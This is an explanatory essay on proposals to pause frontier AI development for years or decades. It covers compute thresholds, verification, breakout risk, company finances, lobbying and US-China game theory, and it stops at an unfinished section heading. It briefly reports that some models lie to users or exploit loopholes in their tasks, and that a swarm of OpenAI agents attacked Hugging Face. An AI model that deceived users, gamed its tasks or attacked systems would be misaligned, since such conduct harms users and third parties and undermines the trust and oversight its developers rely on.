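# Could a decades-long pause in frontier AI development be enforced, and what might bring one about?

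## What a decades-long pause would stop, and who proposes one

A pause on frontier AI development would halt work to make the most capable general-purpose AI systems more capable. Existing systems would stay in use. Researchers, members of the US Congress and some employees of AI companies support versions of the idea. A famous early proposal was for six months, while several current ones would last for ten years or for decades. Most are meant to prevent or postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their proponents doubt that anyone today could align such a system, that is, make it reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.

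### How developers make a frontier model

A model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, consists of a vast list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to an input. During training, developers feed the model data (text, code, problems with checkable answers) and a program adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the outputs. Training also requires compute, which means chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that runs them, and algorithms, the methods for adjusting the parameters. A better algorithm can reach the same capability with less compute, which makes it harder to limit capability by limiting compute.

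Engineers measure the scale of training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform over the whole run. Training has two stages, both of which change the model's parameters. Pre-training, usually the larger stage, gives the model its general abilities. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems.

Training also requires many chips to work together. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that training proceeds in steps, and every chip has to share its results with every other chip before the next step can begin, so a model with a trillion parameters needs tens of thousands of chips communicating as one system. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas. Fithian is an outsider,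 but even if his estimate is off by a factor of two, training Astra was an industrial-scale project.

Inference happens after training, when someone types a question and the finished model computes an answer without changing its parameters. A halt to training would not stop inference. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT exactly as they do now.

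Even a perfectly observed halt to training would not quite freeze what people get out of AI, because they would go on finding better prompts and tools for the old models, and bigger budgets for running them. Models often do better when they use more compute to answer a question, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that a shift toward this use of compute may undermine rules that sort models by their training compute.

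### Why decades and not months

The case for a very long pause rests on how little anyone understands about what training produces. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Researchers cannot read a model's goals from its parameters or edit the parameters to install a chosen goal. Users can still craft inputs that get around current models' restrictions, and some models lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, developers could not rely on the usual engineering approach of letting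 things break and then fixing them. They add that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and that societies take stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

For someone who accepts all this, six months is far too short. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until the critical alignment problems are solved, which could take "potentially decades". Nobody has measured the rate of progress on those problems, so an end date can't be calculated.

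A model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how much depends on that rate. It treats a pause as time in which capability stands still while safety research adds protection. A useful pause has to last long enough to make resumed development acceptably safe, but end before the pausing country's lead over its rivals runs out. In one worked case, the safety research needs 35.5 months and the lead allows 12. Those figures depend on assumptions about how productive safety research is, which is in doubt. Even so, a country that needs a pause longer than its lead cannot do this alone, so a pause of decades has to include its rivals.

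Some people would also use the time for other things. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out an option called Plan S, which commenters on its announcement describe as an attempt to buy more than 25 years. One commenter suggested that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and wanted to raise human intelligence first. One of the plan's authors replied that doing this for the whole population was very unlikely even within sixty years, but that a few decades might improve other things, such as public reasoning about AI and lie-detection technology. Scher and colleagues expect their agreement to appeal also to people with concerns other than extinction, such as mass unemployment, the misuse of AI for weapons, or war between states that are racing each other.

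### Four different demands

People use the word "pause" for proposals that have little in common beyond a wish to go slower.

The open letter of March 2023 called for a short moratorium, in which all AI labs would stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) later quoted in a draft bill on data centers, asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for a government moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. The labs went on training, and no government stepped in. *Coordinated Pausing*, a design for companies, proposes that all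 frontier developers halt certain work whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability, and resume once they have analyzed it and taken precautions.

Pacing means slowing frontier development through rules or waiting periods without stopping it. In July 2026, according to IFP, a US think tank, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for pacing legislation on November 30. According to Common Dreams, it includes independent safety tests, government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Pacing can start with a pause. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*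 is a temporary halt to all capability gains, which a government might enforce by making companies use all their compute for inference until it has more detailed rules ready.

A long pause stops frontier development for a decade or more, or until the world meets a stated test, called the exit condition. Companies might trust each other to keep a six-month pause, but governments that stop for ten years will want verification, meaning ways to check that the others are complying, because the gains from a breakout (a secret or sudden advance by a party that breaks the pause) could be enormous. Their safety then depends on the response window, the time between discovering a breakout and the point when it is too late to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that this window can shrink even while everyone complies, because the world's stock of compute keeps growing and a secret program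 could therefore reach the frozen frontier sooner. The same growth builds up an overhang, meaning capability that could appear quickly when the pause ends because chips and ideas improved in the meantime.

A permanent ban on superintelligence has no exit condition. The statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but allows governments to lift it once there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". It therefore calls for a halt of unknown length, though people often class it as a permanent ban. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It does not specify who would certify the consensus, or how.

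### The main designs

The newest proposal for a long pause is a "hardwired" one. In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on it, and three of them, all Berkeley professors, summarized it in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Governments would halt production of chips that can train new frontier models and gradually retire the older chips. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run approved models quickly but are of no practical use for training. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. They would permit internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. Retiring the old chips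 should also shrink the overhang, since fewer of them would be available when the pause ended.

Wesley Holliday, a co-author of the paper, told Nautilus that they studied only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is doing so. The paper does not try to show that the two leading powers will want to pause.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's main scenario, often comes up in the same conversations, though it mostly describes pacing. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, outlines it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China put nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can audit. Companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI around the level of top human geniuses, keep those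 systems under heavy guard, and set them to work on alignment. *Agreements Have a Clock* dates the agreement to 2029, the pause to 2035 and the restart to 2040. The halt therefore lasts five years and begins with AI far stronger than anything on sale today. The project chose this over a longer stop largely because its members expect agreements between rivals to decay, although one of them conceded in the discussion that Plan S "might even be better".

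Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, but would pause advanced AI development only until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, that violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and that some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. It also describes the bill as unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that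 the day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their earlier summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have tried to apply that wording to models already in use. The version in their release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed humans across most domains or are able to destroy or disempower humanity. Neither summary gives a number that an inspector could check.

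| Proposal | What stops | What stays allowed | How long | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Use of existing systems; training up to GPT-4's level | At least six months | The labs, or governments if the labs do not act |
| Amodei's pacing outline, November 2026 | Models that fail safety tests; for perhaps 60 to 90 days, use of a new model to build its successor | Continued frontier development | Standing rules, with no general halt | US government, with independent evaluators inside companies |
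| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research that advances toward superintelligence | Existing models; training below 10²² FLOP freely, and up to 10²⁴ with approval | Until development can proceed safely, potentially decades | Executive council that starts with the United States and China |
| Hardwired pause, October 2026 | Production of training-capable chips; training of new frontier models | Inference on approved models; declared research in "preserves" | About ten years, perhaps longer | The United States and China as parties, ideally with other states |
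| *AI 2040: Plan A* | From 2029, training outside audited data centers or above a shared ceiling; from 2035, all frontier advances | Progress under the ceiling until 2035; use of top-human-level AI after that | Five-year halt, restart in 2040 | The United States and China jointly |
| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence; for now, advanced AI development | Advanced systems that win federal approval once rules exist | Ban permanent; pause until the rules are in place | New US Department of Artificial Intelligence |

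### What the MIRI limits would mean

Any pause needs a line that developers must not cross. *AI breakout time* lists some options: freezing every company where it stands, letting the laggards catch up with the leader but go no further, stopping at a specified dangerous capability, or capping the chips that any one organization may hold. Scher and colleagues propose limiting the inputs to AI development. Inspectors can count chips and estimate FLOP, but nobody can test for superintelligence without building it.

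Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a trillion trillion operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents of chips together outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A sister draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP and counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, which limits how far companies could improve the models they already had. It also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

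The draft would forbid anyone to train DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B again, though people could go on using them. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released later that year, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Neither is anywhere near the frontier now. Government thresholds have been much higher, and crossing them only triggers extra duties. The *Inference Scaling* report gives 10²⁵ FLOP for the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ for the reporting rule in President Biden's executive order, since rescinded. MIRI's prohibition starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold for systemic risk.

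The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and because better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation every year. It would also cover much ordinary commercial work, so the sister draft lets its governing council exempt fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles by a two-thirds vote.

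The sister draft rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen of them, the chip limit, running continuously at that speed, would need about a week to reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP, two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴, and eight years to repeat DeepSeek-R1. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at half its rated speed would pass 10²⁴ in under six hours. Someone who stays within the chip limit could therefore evade the approval requirement fairly easily, but would struggle to do a forbidden run. That difficulty is reassuring only as long as 10²⁴ FLOP remains too little to build something dangerous.

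The proposals agree less on who would run the pause. Scher and colleagues want an executive council that begins with the United States and China and stays small, so that it can change the rules quickly. The sister draft proposes a new international agency with a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections might leak secrets. In their 2025 abstract, they say they believe the plan would be "technically sufficient" to forestall superintelligence if governments implemented it then, but that the political will did not yet exist. The agreement is supposed to take hold before AI can automate AI research, and by July 2026 the employees who signed the pacing letter claimed that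 their companies were close to automating it fully. If they are right, much of the time for putting the agreement in place has passed.

Delay also increases what a pause has to police. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a similar regime that leaves inference unrestricted on the grounds that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. Once a system is that dangerous, governments would also have to monitor its use, either by detecting prohibited work or by verifying that chips run only approved models.

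### Positions on feasibility

Opinions on whether a long pause could work range from confidence to flat denial:

- Scher and colleagues think the technical means are adequate and that political will is what is missing.
- The three Berkeley professors behind the Mint article consider a hardwired pause both feasible and likely to be sustainable, because so few suppliers control the making of advanced chips.
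- Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".
- Others hold that nobody can ever stop technological progress, a view that *Is a pause enforceable?* reports before suggesting a middle position: governments could enforce a pause until dangerous training runs become too small to catch.
- The AI Futures Project thinks that the United States and China could strike and verify a deal, but would not count on its surviving for many decades.
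- Some critics of Plan A reply that limits on data centers will fail unless governments also stop researchers from sharing new algorithms.
- *The Closing Window* treats restraint as an option that governments could lose if they wait.
- International restraint looks hard to the author of *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, who nonetheless expects that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.
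- On slowing down, as distinct from stopping, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could probably do it without a Chinese agreement and still keep its lead.

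## Commercial and political pressure to keep building

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first major developer of frontier models to go public. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Measured at pricing, this was the largest stock-market debut on record, though Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) notes that SpaceX's June offering ultimately raised $85.7 billion after its banks exercised an option to buy extra shares.

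Anthropic's listing increased the number of people who would lose money if governments stopped frontier training. Its seven founders together hold about 10 percent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), the listing should also make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Ordinary savers now have a stake too, through index funds. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its global indexes on November 30, which obliges the funds that track them to buy the stock.

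Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders. Alongside the flotation, seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron, and $500 million from TSMC. Anthropic will spend much of the money on chips and cloud services from these companies, so they would lose money from a halt both as investors and as sellers. Chip makers are the most exposed, because the hardwired pause would forbid them to make their main AI products. HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81 billion in largest IPO ever*, a machine-assisted compilation of other outlets' reports that may be unreliable, puts Nvidia's value alone at about $3.6 trillion in November.

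OpenAI is still private, and its figures are less reliable. One unnamed source told Reuters in October that OpenAI had told investors it had $50 billion in annualized revenue and projected $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment.

A pause would also reduce governments' tax revenue, though the amount is much harder to estimate than a company's losses. Governments tax AI employees' stock awards (part of Anthropic's proceeds will go toward these taxes), shareholders' gains, and the wages of people who build data centers. They also count on AI for growth and military strength, and national rivalry gives them a reason to tolerate risks they might otherwise regulate.

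### What a freeze would save and what it would strand

Anthropic's published accounts allow a rough estimate of what would happen to a developer that had to stop training but could keep selling access to its existing models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) splits the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026, partly by estimate. The operating loss comes from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and the right-hand column is calculated by subtraction.

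| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Actual | Without training or research |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Computing to serve paying customers | $2.38 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Computing for free users | At most $0.64 billion | At most $0.64 billion |
| Computing for training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | Near zero |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.69 billion | Profit of about $5.2 billion |

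This slightly overstates the profit from a freeze, since Anthropic's staff would keep using Claude internally. Even so, a company that loses money while competing to build new models would have made a large profit if it had stopped building them and kept its customers.

Anthropic has already ordered far more computing than it needs to serve its present customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October. In the first half of the year, it spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. At that rate, serving its present customers takes only about $12 billion of computing a year. To use the full $103 billion of capacity for paying customers alone, it would need around $700 billion in annual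 revenue.

That comparison probably overstates the waste. Anthropic told investors that demand exceeded its available compute, so its customers would use some of the new capacity. But even if the cost of serving them tripled, about two-thirds of the capacity would have no paying customers.

A confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, seen by Reuters, put its computing commitments at $518 billion over a decade. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that the company must pay about 80 percent of that, or some $41 billion a year, whether or not anyone uses the capacity. Later totals are higher, with Reuters giving nearly $900 billion in November and MarketWatch counting up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating the MarketWatch figure as fixed debt,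 because it mixes contracts with different terms and the public filing blacks out the total. After partner fees and marketing, Anthropic's current revenue would leave about $65 billion a year for computing and all other expenses, including salaries. That would cover $41 billion but not $103 billion, so whether Anthropic survived a freeze would depend on which contracts it could get out of.

It would also depend on whether customers kept paying today's prices. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. If every developer had to stop, competitors couldn't overtake Anthropic with a better model, but they could still undercut its prices. Observer argues that several models already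 do most business tasks equally well, so customers choose the cheapest, and a pause would give cheaper models time to catch up. Lower prices would help customers but not shareholders. Buyers at the offer price paid more than 18 times Anthropic's annualized revenue, which makes sense only if they expect revenue to grow a great deal.

### Would a halt crash the economy?

Fithian and Holliday, who helped write the hardwired pause proposal and were interviewed by Nautilus, maintain that the pause would not crash the US economy. The design supports their view because customers would keep the AI they already pay for and chip factories would stay open. Retiring older chips gradually would also give their owners some time to earn back what they spent.

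The claim is weaker for construction and debt. If Anthropic is at all typical, the industry has ordered far more capacity than today's models need, and much of the building would stop under a freeze. Chip and cloud companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars to fund their plans. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers depend on outside financing. If Anthropic could not pay them, some might not be able to pay their lenders.

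A halt would surely lower share prices, but they have been falling without one. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100 index dropped 6.4 percent on November 5, and that by the day of Anthropic's IPO the wider Nasdaq was down more than 11 percent since early October. Investors still put up a record sum for Anthropic two weeks after the November 5 drop. So a sizable fall in AI stocks need not cause a panic, though investors in November were only worried about growth, and a halt would rule much of it out. The claim that there would be no crash seems reasonable if governments announce the halt well ahead, but much less so if the halt is sudden and suppliers still owe their debts.

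Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* goes further and argues that a joint slowdown would be good for every AI company. Businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so each new model brings in less while the cost of building it keeps rising. A company that slowed down alone would lose its position, but if all of them slowed together, their revenue could catch up with their spending. The piece proposes an agreement with China to limit the power capacity of new data centers. It acknowledges that this would probably cause a stock market correction, but argues that this would be better than a worse one after the industry has borrowed more.

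Anthropic's accounts support the claim for developers but not for "every AI player". The company spends at least twice as much on training and research as on serving its customers. But the capital it loses to a race is income for Nvidia, which sells to all the racers and so has no reason to want the race to end. Developers who are behind would also object to an agreement that fixed them in second or third place.

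### Why one company cannot stop alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, once included a pledge to pause development, by itself if necessary, if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

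The argument for continuing is that a developer that stops alone will lose customers to its rivals' newer models, and with them the revenue that pays for its computing contracts. The dangerous system would still be built, perhaps a few months later and by someone less careful. Business customers do switch between developers. In September, Reuters cited data from the expense platform Ramp in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13 percent of the business AI spending Ramp tracked and Anthropic's Claude Fable for about 8 percent.

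In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the company's prospectus as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does, except that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators even if the rest of the industry did not. On this reading, Anthropic's business plan depends mainly on having AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at that.

Anthropic's announcement of November 30 seems to point the other way. Amodei said that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, and would wait longer if the results did not satisfy it. No incident had prompted the delay. In WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.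 UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admits will make up for part of the lost time.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, to $106.45. The rise is weak evidence that investors do not mind a company slowing down. Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its prospectus on October 26, so anyone who had read the filing already knew about it, and Tech Trenches notes that the index funds were buying that same day. The shares had also dipped below their offer price the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery.

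Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original date and will not know when training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, though, so Anthropic probably did move the date. It still released new Claude models on September 22 and November 9.

The delay shows that a leading developer can give up a few weeks without investors punishing it. A ten-year pause would be about 87 times as long. Amodei's account of an earlier decision suggests how quickly a developer can lose ground. He wrote in October that by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up a large part of a lead of only several months.

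### Amodei's case against a pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of two essays setting out his position, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. He was convinced because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous system might behave. He believes current models can teach researchers more, and that an extra year or two of alignment work on these models could greatly reduce the risk.

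In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The first reason is a good argument against a pause by the United States alone. It is much weaker against a pause that China has joined and both sides can verify, which is the only kind most advocates of a long halt are asking for. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, his case must rest on his other two reasons.

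The benefits are real, and Amodei has a personal reason to care about them, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A freeze that allows inference would keep whatever current models can contribute to medicine, but some patients would die waiting for advances that need better models. Whether a pause is justified despite those deaths depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it, and so on the third reason, that developers can build AI safely. Amodei mostly asserts this. As thezvi observes, he does not explain why he believes it or how Anthropic would find out in time if it were wrong.

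Instead of a pause he wants a federal law with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks before training a new model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would run the safety tests.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of employees, much as bank supervisors do.
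- The regulator could lengthen the initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successor.
- Past certain levels of capability, which the regulator would set, companies could not train or deploy a model unless its safeguards had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a limit on the computing power that goes into new capabilities.

States could pass stricter laws of their own, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has started to apply some of its recommendations to itself, including a 14-day wait, which is much shorter than the one it recommends for everyone.

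Most of these rules would slow development by weeks or months at each step. The last rule could in principle stop it, if a regulator set a threshold that no company could meet. The law's effect therefore depends on who sets the thresholds and how well anyone can test for danger. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams, doubt that regulators can judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to predict reliably what a model might do later. They fear that companies would carry on as dangerously as before, but with official approval. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short to keep progress from accelerating dramatically.

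### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with the limits rising as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. At each threshold, a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before going on. The main test at the first threshold would be whether humans can still monitor what the model is doing. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

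They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other tests to locate the thresholds. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently and that it misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. A regulator who relied on perplexity alone could therefore miss a large improvement in what a model can do. OpenAI will publish its own figures, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from its internal code.

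The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. It also gives governments no particular role. Altman's description of it as a high-level idea seems fair.

Altman and Brockman confirm that slowing down alone is hard. They write that OpenAI's pause in September, which followed an incident with one of its agents, came "at a real competitive cost", and that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Amodei wants a law and OpenAI wants shared standards, either of which would also bind their rivals. Companies may not be able to agree on such rules privately. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

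### Lobbying, and who turns up to fight

Anthropic's lobbyists have asked Congress for a law rather different from the one its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, says the company has supported only one federal bill, a draft from October 2026. According to Common Dreams's summary of his account, the draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and kept the government from blocking dangerous models unless catastrophic harm was imminent. After it leaked, one of the company's top lobbyists publicly promised to revise it. Amodei now says he will make a strong law one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing such laws in practice. To test this, he suggests writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether the company backs it.

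Others suspect Anthropic of being too eager for regulation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it in 2025 of using fear to secure rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is public and most people distrust the companies. The two suspicions could both be true, since a market leader can want light rules for itself and still like rules that are expensive for newcomers.

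The costs of a law imposing a long pause would fall on a small number of companies and investors who know exactly what they stand to lose. Anthropic's seven founders hold an average of about $21 billion each, and it would be rational for them to spend heavily to protect it. The main benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, would be spread over everyone alive and people not yet born. Nobody could point to the disaster the law had prevented, and people rarely hire lobbyists to secure benefits that are so widely shared and hard to see.

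Public anger can overcome this pressure for a while. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that before the flotation some investors worried about a regulatory crackdown by the Democratic-led Congress due in 2027. But passing a law takes only one favorable year, and a ten-year pause would have to survive five Congresses. Opponents could weaken it without repealing it when few voters were paying attention, by winning an exemption in one session and cutting the inspectors' budget in the next, and its defenders would have to fight every attempt.

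A pause would in time create its own lobby. Makers of inference-only chips would depend on it, and companies that already had approved models would be protected from newcomers building better ones. They would defend the pause harder if that market were more profitable. If the lack of new models led to a price war, they might prefer to go back to competing to build better ones.

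## Getting the United States and China to agree

A US law that stopped frontier training would leave Chinese developers free to carry on. Amodei expresses a version of this worry when he warns that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A simple example from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, shows when the worry is justified and what would have to change before two rivals could stop.

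### A two-country example

Two countries each decide whether to race or to pause. Each receives a payoff of 6 if both pause and 5 if both race. If only one races, it receives 10 and the other receives 0. If either country races, there is also a probability q of a catastrophe, which leaves both countries with −100 instead of these payoffs. The numbers are illustrative.

| What a country does | Payoff without a catastrophe | Expected payoff if q is 1 percent | Expected payoff if q is 10 percent |
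|---|---|---|---|
| Races while its rival pauses | 10 | 8.9 | −1 |
| Pauses, and its rival pauses | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Races, and its rival races | 5 | 3.95 | −5.5 |
| Pauses while its rival races | 0 | −1 | −10 |

When q is 1 percent, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and each expects a payoff of 3.95, although each would get 6 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause is worthless on its own because each side gains by breaking it.

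A higher q changes the incentives. A country that cheats while its rival pauses expects a payoff of 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q. This falls below 6, the payoff when both pause, once q exceeds 4/110, or about 3.6 percent. Above that threshold, a country that is sure its rival will pause has a selfish reason to pause too. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, well above that threshold.

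Mutual racing is still stable. If one country is racing, the catastrophe may happen whether or not the other joins in. For the other country, the expected payoff is 5 − 105q from joining and −100q from staying out, so joining is better by 5(1 − q), which is positive for every q below 1. If q is 10 percent, each country expects −5.5 from racing. Both would like the race to end, but neither can improve its own payoff by leaving first.

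So each country's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to pause. When q is 10 percent, pausing is the better bet if the rival's chance of pausing is above 39 percent, and when q is 5 percent, the threshold rises to 76 percent. A more fearful country needs less assurance that its rival will pause, but it always needs some.

Fear on one side is not enough either. If Washington puts q at 10 percent and Beijing puts it at 1 percent, Beijing expects a payoff of 8.9 from cheating, so it will cheat. Washington can work this out, so it keeps racing. For the pause to hold, each government has to believe in the danger, know that the other does too, and be able to see that the other has stopped.

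In the example, a second racer adds no risk, but competition may lead countries to cut corners. Suppose one country racing alone would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If joining the race would raise the risk above 14.3 percent, the other country would do better to stay out, even without an agreement. Nobody can measure that increase, but a country that believes the risk would rise that much has a reason to slow down first.

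### How much time a lead buys

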